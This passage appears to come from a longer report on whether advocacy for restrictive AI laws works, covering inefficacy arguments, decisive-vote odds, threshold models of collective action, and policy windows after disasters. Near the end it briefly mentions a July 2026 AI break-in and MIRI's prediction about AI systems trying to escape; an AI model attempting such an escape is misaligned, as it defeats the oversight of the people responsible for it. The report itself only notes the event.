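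The unsold shirts are what Budolfson calls a buffer, slack in the system that absorbs small changes. He finds buffers in real supply chains too, such as the unsold meat that shops pass on to dog-food plants. In his view, the number of people involved matters much less than how far things are from the nearest tipping point. One in *n* would be a reasonable guess for someone who knew nothing about that distance, but people usually know something about it.

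In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Brian Hedden answers that buffers move the tipping points but don't eliminate them. A buffer that makes a tipping point harder to hit generally also makes the effect of hitting it larger. The T-shirt example works only because Budolfson supplies the sales figures. Real shoppers have no idea where the tipping points for chicken production are, and Hedden doubts that industry experts could find them, since lower profits this year may discourage investment for years afterwards. He adds that the expected effect does not have to equal the average effect to make a purchase wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred meals, an expected increase of a hundredth of a chicken is enough. But he concedes that logic alone cannot show that small acts are worthwhile, because the answer depends on what the person knows. Voters can read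 polls, so they often know that they are far from a tie.

It is easier to judge how close a bill is to passing than how close a butcher is to changing an order. As with an election, some of the relevant information is public, since anyone can look up a bill's sponsors and presidents announce their vetoes. When a bill has few supporters, one more letter this month is very unlikely to change the outcome, and Budolfson's objection applies almost fully. Hedden also notes that his own reply would be weaker if someone could keep demand from ever coming near the tipping point. He sees little reason to expect this of chicken producers, but it is easier to imagine in politics, where an industry may spend more against a bill as the bill gains support.

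Budolfson stipulates that Richard's shirts disintegrate within a month, so nothing carries over to the next, but support for a bill can. A legislator who sponsors a doomed bill this year may well sponsor its successor. In that case, a letter that didn't change this year's outcome has still reduced how much more support the next bill needs. How much this helps depends on how long legislators' support lasts, which can't be determined by philosophical argument.

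In another reply, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that if the buffers are so large that an individual shouldn't bother, then the whole group of would-be participants shouldn't bother either. This seems right when no realistic number of extra people could use up the buffer. It is less convincing when enough people could do so but probably won't. For example, a million letters might pass a bill, but if only 20,000 are expected, one more has almost no chance of changing the result. Someone could then doubt that her own letter would matter and still think that an organised campaign to produce a million might work.

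*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* applies evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had performed them, to people whose choices resemble one another. If a voter stays at home, that is evidence that people who think like her are staying at home too, so she may have reason to vote even in a state where her candidate is over 99% certain to win. Evidential decision theory may be a good theory of rational choice, but it cannot increase a campaign's marginal effect, which includes only what the campaign causes.

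Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, apply expected-value reasoning to the choice between campaigns. They recommend organising, lobbying and getting out the vote in tight elections over arguing with hostile strangers on social media, because these are more likely to succeed and would achieve more if they did. They borrow an example from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, in which three people find two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One person has $5, another has $10, and the third has only a quarter. The quarter's value depends entirely on how much the others put in. Their $15 buys three bars and the quarter adds nothing, but if they had put in $15.75, the quarter would have bought a fourth bar.

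### The odds of a decisive vote

Elections are a useful example because statisticians have estimated the chance that one small act changes the result. A US presidential candidate wins by collecting enough states, so a vote is decisive only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used forecasts from a week before the 2008 election to estimate the chance that each state would be needed to win, then multiplied it by the chance of a tie there in that case. A vote had roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and a 1 in 60 million chance on average across the country.

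Those odds are long, but much better than some theorists have supposed. In *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), Toby Ord discusses a model by the philosopher Jason Brennan that puts the chance of a decisive vote at about 1 in 10<sup>2,659</sup>. The model treats each voter as a weighted coin with, for example, a 50.5% chance of landing on one candidate. With over a hundred million such coins, the result is almost always very close to 50.5%, so a tie is virtually impossible. But the model wrongly assumes that the 50.5% is known in advance. Ord points out that if it could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a decisive vote is again roughly one in *n*, where *n* is the number of voters. He also gives a counterexample from Victoria, Australia, where a single vote out of nearly 2.5 million decided control of the upper house in 1985.

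Ord derives a lower bound for these odds from very little information. In a two-candidate race decided by simple majority, the chance of casting the decisive vote is at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters, *n*. The only substantive assumption is that the forecast has a single peak, with results becoming less likely the further they are from it. A tie is then at least as likely as any other result on the side without the peak. The lower bound is one in *n* if the race is even, one in 5*n* if the underdog has a 10% chance, and one in 50*n* if the underdog has a 1% chance. This agrees with the lower end of the logistic curve, where the value of a push is also roughly proportional to the law's existing chance of passing.

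One in *n* can be far too high when the underdog has almost no chance of winning. Commenting on Ord's result in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman noted that 15 to 20 million Californians would vote for president and that the chance of a tie there was much less than 1 in 20 million. Ord's floor was almost zero in California because the underdog had almost no chance there.

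A tiny chance of changing an outcome can be worth pursuing when the outcome affects everyone. The philosopher Zach Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who forecast AI regulation) argues in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that a public-spirited person should vote if two conditions hold. Her chance of casting the decisive vote must be at least one divided by the number of citizens, and the better candidate must benefit the average citizen by more than twice what she gives up by voting. The size of the population then cancels out, because a decisive vote is less likely in a larger country but benefits more people. He thinks both conditions are often met when each candidate has at least a 10% chance of winning. The same arithmetic would apply to advocacy for a law on frontier AI, and to advocacy against it by people who expect it to do harm.

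Past margins are a poor guide to the chance that one more vote or phone call will change an outcome. Before the 2024 election, some people inferred from recent presidential races, which had been decided by fewer than 100,000 votes, that a swing-state vote had a 1 in 100,000 chance of mattering. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Eric Neyman (2024) estimated about 1 in 3 million for Pennsylvania, the most important swing state, and about 1 in a million a week before election day, when the race was still close. The 1 in 100,000 figure relied on knowing that the past races had been close, and nobody could know in advance that the next one would be. Campaigners risk the same error if they see a bill fail by two votes and conclude that a few more phone calls will pass the next one.

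By these estimates, a letter that raised a law's chance of passing by a thousandth of a percentage point, far too little to show up in a forecast, would help the law as much as 600 average votes helped a candidate in 2008. Neyman guessed that $1,000 could win one extra swing-state vote, and that a typical one had a 1 in 6 million chance of deciding the election. At that rate, raising a presidential candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point costs about $60 million, and PauseAI's entire spending since 2023 would buy less than a hundredth of a point. The comparison is rough, because a pause is much further from an even chance than that election was, and far fewer people are spending money on it. But it shows that a small group could have an effect too small for it to detect and still improve its odds more per dollar than a presidential campaign does.

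### Whether, when, how strict and for how long

The discussion so far has been about whether a law passes. Even if a law would pass without any campaign, advocacy might still change when it passes, how strict it is, and whether it survives.

The effect of a small shift in the odds is clearest in when a law passes. Suppose Congress has a 10% chance of passing a licensing law in any given year, and a continuous campaign raises that to 12%. The average wait falls from ten years to a little over eight. The campaign raises the chance of passage within nine years from about 61% to 68%, but the chance within thirty years only from 96% to 98%. For somebody worried about models that companies will train in the next few years, the shorter wait may matter more than the two-point gain over thirty years.

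A campaign can change how strict an AI law is without changing the chance that one passes. Suppose a frightened Congress is 90% certain to pass some AI law, whatever campaigners do. It could stop at rules on reporting and testing, or it could add a power to block models or limits on how fast capabilities grow, as in the SAFE AI Act. If a campaign raises the chance of a blocking power from 30% to 40%, a forecaster who asks only whether Congress will regulate AI will record no effect, even though developers face a greater risk of having their models blocked.

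Passing a rule does not ensure that it lasts. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. A statute is harder to undo, but a later Congress can repeal it, and a regulator without money or staff may do little to enforce it. Organised supporters might prevent either outcome, including supporters whose marginal effect on the law's passage was zero.

One way to combine all four is to ask whether a particular policy will be in force on a particular date, for example whether the federal government will have the power to block dangerous models on January 1, 2030. A campaign could raise that probability by getting the law passed sooner, getting the power into the bill, or defeating a repeal. It is best to choose the power and the date before the campaign begins, so that its organisers can't pick whichever of the four moved in their favour and its critics can't pick one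 that didn't.

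## Threshold models of collective action

Unlike shoppers buying chicken, people deciding whether to join a political campaign often consider who else is taking part. Few people want to be the only one at a protest, and few legislators want to be the only sponsor of a bill that their colleagues find eccentric. One more campaigner may therefore add more than her own effort, but only if somebody was waiting for others to join first. That person may then bring in somebody else.

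### Granovetter's crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each one. Its main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but Granovetter also meant the model to apply to strikes, voting and the spread of inventions. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she does. An instigator has a threshold of zero.

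In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Raising one person's threshold by one has cut the number of rioters from 100 to one. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

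For any crowd, let F(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* has already acted, everyone with a threshold of *r* or lower acts next, so participation moves from *r* to F(*r*). It stops changing when F(*r*) = *r*. On a graph of F(*x*) against *x*, participation rises as long as the curve is above the 45-degree line and stops where the curve first meets it. In the original crowd, that happens only when everyone has joined. With the one threshold changed, it happens when only one person has acted.

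Thresholds that follow a bell curve can produce equally abrupt results. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread. With a small spread, no more than about six people join. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, because a wider spread includes more people who will join early.

By the same arithmetic, a growing movement can look like a failure until just before it succeeds. In a large public with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, fewer than 1% of people act. If campaigners turn a random 3% of the public into instigators, about 5.5% act in the end. If they turn 4%, nearly everybody does. Somebody who evaluated the campaign at 3% would correctly report that each recruit had brought in less than one other person on average, but would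 greatly underestimate the effect of recruiting another 1% of the public if they assumed the same rate would continue.

The outcome also depends on who knows whom. Suppose that 48 people in a crowd of 100 have acted, and that a woman with a threshold of 50% counts each friend as two strangers. If she has 20 friends there and 15 of them have acted, the crowd looks to her like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. But friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter and his co-workers added them to simulations of the crowd in which everyone would otherwise have rioted, the most common result was a single rioter. The sociologist Damon Centola tested reinforcement by contacts in an experiment published in 2010. He found that people were more likely to join an online health forum when several of their contacts had joined than when only one had.

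### Support that people hide

Thresholds may explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) gives several examples. A CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure sixteen months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Early in 1917, Lenin told Swiss listeners that people his age would not live to see a revolution in Russia, which began within weeks.

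Kuran, an economist, distinguished the preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the one she expresses in public. Publicly supporting either side brings rewards and punishments that depend on how many others support it, and she loses some integrity if she hides her real view. She knows she can't change the government alone, so she weighs only these personal consequences. A government that most people hate can therefore have nearly unanimous public support. If the opposition suddenly looks a little stronger, the people who hate the government most will speak out, which makes it safer for others to follow.

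Kuran's examples show that exposing hidden support for an opposition can start a revolution in some societies but not in others. In one imagined society, nobody openly opposes the government, but if people came to believe that more than 20% did, the opposition would grow until everyone had joined it. In another, no revelation could start a revolution, because even a large opposition would attract too few people to sustain itself. Kuran also showed that persuasion may have no visible effect, by describing a society in which a fifth of the people wholeheartedly favour the opposition but all of them stay silent.

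He chose to study only revolutions that nobody expected, so his cases can't show how often hidden discontent stays hidden. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020) simulated his theory on a computer and found that cascades were rare but sweeping. The influence of the first movers mattered considerably less than how much the early followers knew about everyone else's behaviour.

The 1989 protests in Leipzig, East Germany, fit threshold models well. About 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church on September 4, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* Residents demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row starting on September 25, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on November 6, according to Susanne Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). The Berlin Wall fell a few days later. Before 1989, the regime had faced no mass demonstrations since it violently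 suppressed a mass revolt in 1953.

In an earlier article, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann studied five cycles of Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, 42 demonstrations in all. She interpreted them as an informational cascade, in which each turnout made public some of what people had privately known about the regime. If she is right, a crowd's effect depends partly on how far it exceeds what people expected, and a protest by a thousand ordinary citizens reveals more than one by a thousand known dissidents.

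A small model in Lohmann's 1997 article shows how much can depend on expectations. Ten people would each gain one unit if a revolt succeeded, and it succeeds if at least three take part. Each person's cost of joining is equally likely to be anything from zero to one, and she knows only her own. She joins if her cost is lower than her chance of being the decisive participant. Three patterns of behaviour are then self-consistent: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of about 3.6%, or each joins with a probability of about 28%. Although people's preferences are the same in all three cases, the revolt's chance of success is zero in the first, about half a percent in the second, and about 57% in the third.

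Lohmann reviewed *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp with Voss and Gern, which explained the protests partly by people's belief that their own participation made a difference. She objected that the book's surveys dated from late 1990, when respondents already knew the protests had succeeded. Opp replied that the surveys suggested protesters had overestimated their chances, and that such data revealed more about protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and no empirical input.

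Leipzig is weak evidence for the value of professional campaigning, because no group organised the decisive gathering of October 9, according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*. In *East Germany 1989*, Gareth Dale reports that Opp and his colleagues found opposition groups had very little success in getting others to protest. But Deutschlandmuseum credits civil rights activists with restarting the Monday demonstrations. Both accounts could be right. A few activists may have had a threshold of zero, and their organisations may have made little difference once the crowds were growing.

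These models are harder to apply to a democracy. East Germans could not safely tell a pollster that they wanted a new government, whereas Americans can vote in secret and regularly tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. A demonstration in Washington therefore reveals less about what people think than one in Leipzig did, though it may reveal how many of them care enough to protest.

### Tipping points of 25% and 3.5%

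Activists often cite two percentages from this research, but the two measure different things. The first comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name, and the researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

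The confederates failed in all five groups where they made up less than 25% of the members. By the last round, only 6% of the other participants in those groups, on average, were using the new name. In the five groups with 25–31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough for the attempt to succeed rather than fail.

The experiment by Centola and colleagues is good evidence that tipping points exist, since they could vary the size of the minority and hold nearly everything else fixed. But it is poor evidence that 25% of a parliament or a public is enough to change AI policy, and they warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Participants had no reason to care what the face was called and were paid to agree with one another, whereas some companies affected by AI policy have billions of dollars invested in the status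 quo. Centola and colleagues expected a bias towards the old convention to raise the required share only slightly, but they based this on their model, not on the experiment.

The 3.5% figure comes from data that the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, according to an overview by the Commons Library. All the campaigns sought to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. A campaign counted as successful if it fully achieved its aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed after at least 3.5% of the population took part in a single peak event, such as a mass demonstration.

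Chenoweth has since called the rule a tendency rather than a law (*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, 2024). An uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. According to the Commons Library, Chenoweth also warned that the rule may not apply to reform movements, and that nobody knows whether it will hold once organisers deliberately aim for 3.5%.

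Cause and effect are hard to separate here as well. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks under what circumstances so many people could protest peacefully. A government that cannot keep 3.5% of its people off the streets may already be losing control of its police and army, in which case the crowd is partly a result of the collapse.

AI campaigners are far from this figure. It would mean more than 11 million people in the United States and about 2.4 million in Britain. PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew 300, according to da Rui and Fournes. But a government can pass a licensing law and stay in office, so a campaign for such a law may not need as many people as it takes to bring down a dictator.

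### Legislators and experts who worry in private

Hidden support is probably more common among officials and experts than among voters. Pollsters ask the public about AI every month, but nobody publishes what legislators tell their staff or what researchers tell each other in private. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recalls that a man with a vote on his appointment said Sunstein would be great for the job, but that he was of course voting against him.

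Suppose a legislature has 100 members (the numbers here are invented). Five will call for limits on frontier AI regardless of what others do. Another 20 will do so once ten colleagues have, and 30 more once 25 have. The other 45 never will. Without a campaign, only the five speak. Now suppose a campaign asks every member to sign a statement that it will publish only if at least 20 sign. The 20 cautious members can sign without risking being nearly alone, so the statement is published with 25 names. The next 30 then add theirs, which raises public support from five members to 55, although none of them has changed her mind about AI.

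Publication is essential because it lets everyone see the list and know that everyone else can see it, which makes the support common knowledge. If the campaign had briefed the same members but kept their answers confidential, each would still have thought she was nearly alone. An open letter can do the same for scientists who would rather not be the first to sound alarmist. The simulation of Kuran's theory suggests that campaigns should try to reach the people who would be sixth or seventh to speak, and give them an accurate count of who already has.

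The example also shows the limits of revealing support. The 45 holdouts will not join however many colleagues do, and they are more than enough to uphold a president's veto. Members who have joined may also leave. Granovetter noted that a cautious person might join a riot when half the crowd had and leave when 90% had, for fear that so large a riot would bring reprisals. Similarly, a legislator might sign an early, symbolic statement and then withdraw when the bill becomes likely to pass and AI companies start spending against it. Sunstein's voter had told Sunstein frankly what he thought, so his obstacle was presumably not ignorance of how many people agreed with him.

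A real example may be Saskia Bricmont, the member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI's campaigners but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians in her position need "a constituency politicians can actually see and count". They say letters from constituents need not be eloquent, since their purpose is to show that voters care enough to write and will remember the issue at the next election. Fournes compares officials to the fund managers he observed when he worked in quantitative finance. He writes that a manager is oddly safe when their investments track those of other managers.

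Bricmont's request, which comes from the campaigners' own report, only partly fits the theory of hidden support, because she expressed her agreement openly at a conference. She asked for political cover from voters. If many of her constituents already worry about AI, a letter-writing campaign could provide that cover by making them visible. If few do, the campaigners have to persuade people first, which is slower and more expensive. She also asked only for "more" support, so nobody can check whether the threshold has been met. She might have needed a hundred letters or a hundred thousand, and she is one of 720 members.

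### Large effects that are hard to foresee

In threshold models, a society just short of a tipping point can look the same as one where no advocacy would work. Years of failure therefore do not show whether advocacy is futile or close to succeeding, though the models suggest that most attempts will fail.

Granovetter calculated what happens if crowds of 100 form at random from a city where each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of the crowds contain no instigator (someone with a threshold of 0%). Another 14% contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so in about half of the crowds at most one person riots. The same assumptions imply that the chance of all 100 joining is only about 2.7%. Replacing one random member with a guaranteed instigator nearly doubles that chance to about 5.3%, which still leaves about a 95% chance that the cascade is incomplete. Those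 odds are attractive for somebody who cares a great deal about the outcome, but they come from a city that is unusually sensitive to small changes.

Real people are also less rigid than these thresholds imply. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated crowds of 100 at the critical point Granovetter identified, where thresholds averaged 25 with a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people occasionally acted too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3%, participation reached 100% within about 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 did so in ten rounds, while outcomes in groups of ten remained very unpredictable.

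In a large public that is ready to move, somebody will eventually go first by accident, so a committed instigator may only make the cascade happen sooner. That could still matter a good deal to advocates if the alternative is several more years of unrestricted development. Macy and Evtushenko advise leaders of large groups to focus on raising general interest, and leaders of small ones to make sure that the instigators turn up. A congressional committee is closer to the small group, so one more or one fewer willing member could decide whether anything happens.

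This flexibility makes the theory easy to abuse. Organisers can explain a campaign's success by saying that society was ready to tip, and its failure by saying that society was not ready yet. Kuran observed that revolutions look inevitable afterwards because people start talking about grievances they had kept secret, and almost any writer can then build an explanation. Someone who takes an open letter's success as proof of hidden support, and its failure as proof that the support is still hidden, is not testing whether that support exists.

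Researchers can test threshold models by estimating thresholds in one group and using them to predict behavior in another. Granovetter described an attempt by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. The better results are weaker evidence than they appear, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance.

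ControlAI's public statement for legislators would allow a similar test. Researchers could record the order in which members of one parliament signed, estimate who waits for whom, and predict the order in another. They would have to separate the influence of colleagues from reactions to the same news. Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without imitating one another. Ten legislators who sign in the week after a frightening AI incident may likewise be reacting to the incident and not to each other. If, in weeks without such news, members are no more likely to sign after their close colleagues have signed, the threshold model is wrong for that parliament. A campaigner who believes that a parliament is about to tip can also write down beforehand how many signatures it will take and how soon the other members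 will follow, then check whether they do once she has that many.

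## Policy windows and warning shots

When many legislators react at once to the same frightening news, a bill's prospects can change within weeks. Supporters of restrictive AI policy disagree about how much campaigning beforehand matters. Some expect legislators to be persuaded mainly by an accident, which would make earlier campaigning largely a waste. Others think an accident will change little unless someone has prepared for it. Political scientists have studied such moments since the 1980s, mostly in the United States, and an AI incident in July 2026 provided a partial test.

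### How problems, proposals and politics join

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and concluded that three largely independent "streams" run through government.

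The problem stream consists of conditions that people think the government should do something about. Officials notice them through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and focusing events, which are sudden, visible incidents such as plane crashes. The proposal stream consists of ideas that specialists draft, criticise and recombine, often for years. An idea tends to survive if it looks workable and affordable and fits the specialists' values. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the public mood and the balance of organised interests.

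A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to bring together a problem, a proposal and political support. Kingdon called these advocates policy entrepreneurs. They often start with a proposal and then look for a problem to attach it to. For example, advocates of federal money for urban transit presented it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then for air pollution, and then for the energy shortage.

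Some windows are predictable, such as the start of a new administration, and others follow a disaster. Kingdon thought they were usually short. A window may close because officials decide they have dealt with the problem or lose interest after failing to, because a key supporter leaves, or because nobody has a workable proposal ready. He therefore saw some use in speeches, hearings and bills with no chance of passing, because they "soften up" the people who will have to accept the idea later.

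If Kingdon is right, a campaign can matter years after it appears to have failed. But his theory is as easy as the threshold models to fit to events after the fact, and it gives no estimate of how much difference any one policy entrepreneur makes.

### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and found that a policy often hardly changes for decades and then changes a great deal at once. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. During the stable period, a small group of officials, companies and experts controls the subject and maintains a favourable public image of it. Critics can break this control by changing the image or by taking the subject to a different venue, such as a court, a state government or another congressional committee. Each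 success attracts attention, which makes the next one easier.

Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s, a single agency both promoted and regulated it, overseen by a friendly congressional committee, and press coverage was mostly enthusiastic. From the late 1960s, opponents challenged reactors in licensing hearings and in court, and coverage turned negative. Congress broke up the agency in 1974. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand explain much of that decline, so opponents weren't responsible for all of it. But the case shows that a powerful industry can lose its political protection before a major accident.

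Jones and Baumgartner later examined annual changes in US federal spending since the 1940s, in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They found far more tiny changes and far more huge ones than in the rough bell curve expected if budgets responded smoothly to many independent pressures. They attributed this to limited attention and to institutional friction, such as the number of approvals a law needs. Pressure can therefore build for years without visible effect before policy changes substantially.

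Yearly results are therefore a poor guide to a campaign's value, as in the threshold models, but here there is also a base rate for policy change. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and four colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues for up to four years, chosen by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had recently worked on. Policy did not change at all on about 60% of the issues, but where it did, the change was usually substantial. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

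The 40% success rate is probably closer to a ceiling than a starting probability for a pause on AI. Many of the 98 issues were obscure, such as the rate at which Medicare pays for a procedure, and few threatened an industry's whole business. The weak effect of resources is more encouraging for campaigners, but both sides of an issue often have money, and a rich industry defending the status quo wins whenever policy stays the same.

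### When disasters lead to laws

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) asked which disasters open a policy window. It defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Such events are only "potential" focusing events because many of them lead to nothing.

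Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Hurricanes did enormous damage, but Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims, because hardly any organised group was pressing for measures to reduce future damage. An organised group of geologists and engineers did press for such measures for earthquakes, and after an earthquake Congress talked much more about prevention. Both sides of the nuclear power debate were well organised, and an accident tended to give them more to argue about.

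His best example of an event that led to a law is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for some 14 years, and one of the main obstacles was whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. After the spill, the side that wanted to override them gave way, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. Schubert remarks that people react little to oil spills, but this one broke the deadlock, although it did so with bills that Congress had been discussing since the 1970s.

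The American drug law of 1962 is arguably a closer parallel to restrictive AI policy. Sen. Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad, and that a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the US market. By October, Congress had passed a law requiring companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. The United States had mostly escaped the disaster, so this was what people in the AI debate call a warning shot. But the law was only partly a response to it. Kefauver's original complaint was largely about prices, and Congress dropped his main provisions on them. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety.

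Preparation can also fail, even after a terrible event and with overwhelming public support. When a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, gun-control groups already existed, senators soon had a bill on background checks, and about nine in ten Americans supported such checks in polls. The bill got 54 votes in the Senate in April 2013 and needed 60. Congress passed a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after another school massacre. The 2013 defeat is a reason for caution about crediting that law to a decade of organising.

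### Waiting for a disaster

The case for relying on a warning shot is that people believe what they can see, so one incident on the evening news may persuade more senators than years of papers about hypothetical AI behaviour. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points out that crises are now the most common occasions for cooperation between the parties in Congress, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. On this view, an accident would persuade the same people that a campaigner spends 2025 persuading one by one, but faster and without the expense of a campaign.

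Holly Elmore of PauseAI US rejects this. She argues that an incident works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly, and have some idea of what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. News arrives one hospital at a time, and early reports blame a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. She also finds it callous to hope for the kind of disaster she is trying to prevent.

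MIRI's leaders make a similar case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that any AI disaster humanity survives will probably come from a fairly weak system, so companies can explain it away. If a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen, for instance, companies may say they need to hurry and build better defences. It also notes that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, although many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic. By contrast, some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before September 11, 2001, and they used the attacks as their opportunity even though Iraq had not carried them out.

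The comparison with Iraq is uncomfortable for MIRI because it suggests that preparation can matter more than whether the proposal addresses the problem. People who want faster AI development can prepare too. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials spent far more on science and education to catch up, and an alarming AI system built in China could well have the same effect in Washington. The virus example is also weaker than it looks. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges in a note that by 2025, five years after the pandemic began, the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research.

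Yudkowsky had made a related claim in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but groups of three reported it only 38% of the time, presumably because each student saw the others staying calm. A fire alarm solves this problem by making it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can. He expected experts to still disagree about how near AGI was shortly before somebody built it.

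In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Grace objected that the fire alarm analogy made an alarm sound too much like an all-or-nothing event, when many smaller signals can make it more respectable to worry. Later events supported her. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the statements that scientists signed the following spring made concern about AI far more respectable.

Yudkowsky's narrower claim has held up so far. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the July 2026 break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Yet in September the president called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A warning that leaves this much disagreement about the danger isn't a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. MIRI's more pessimistic prediction, that it "won't be news" when AI systems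 try a little harder to escape, has done badly, since the break-in was news for months.

### What preparation is worth

The two sides can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a policy window opens in the next few years. If one opens, a restrictive law has a 20% chance of passing without preparation and a 30% chance with it. If no window opens, the law has a 2% chance either way. (All these numbers are invented.) Then:

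- without preparation, the chance is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 12.8%
- with preparation, the chance is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 18.8%

Preparation adds six percentage points to the law's overall chance of passing, which is the chance of a window multiplied by the improvement within it. The disaster has a larger effect in this example, as those who would wait for one expect, because a window makes the law ten times as likely even without preparation. But preparation still raises the overall chance by nearly half.

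Under this model, preparation is worthless if no window opens, or if one opens only after the groups have run out of money and their allies have left office. It is also worthless if a proposal is easy to produce on the spot, since a competent legislative staff can draft a bill in a few weeks. And it adds almost nothing if a hostile president will block the law anyway. If a bill had only a 5% chance of surviving the president, preparation that raised its chance of passing Congress during a window from 40% to 60% would add 0.6 percentage points to its overall chance of becoming law, instead of six.

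A group with limited money also has to consider saving it until a window opens. With a 60% chance of a window, early spending has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, whereas saved money can still be used for something else. If that other use is as valuable as late spending on the law, a dollar spent early has to do at least 1.67 times as much good within the window as a dollar spent late to justify not waiting. That ratio seems plausible for building trust with legislators, which takes years, and much less plausible for advertising.

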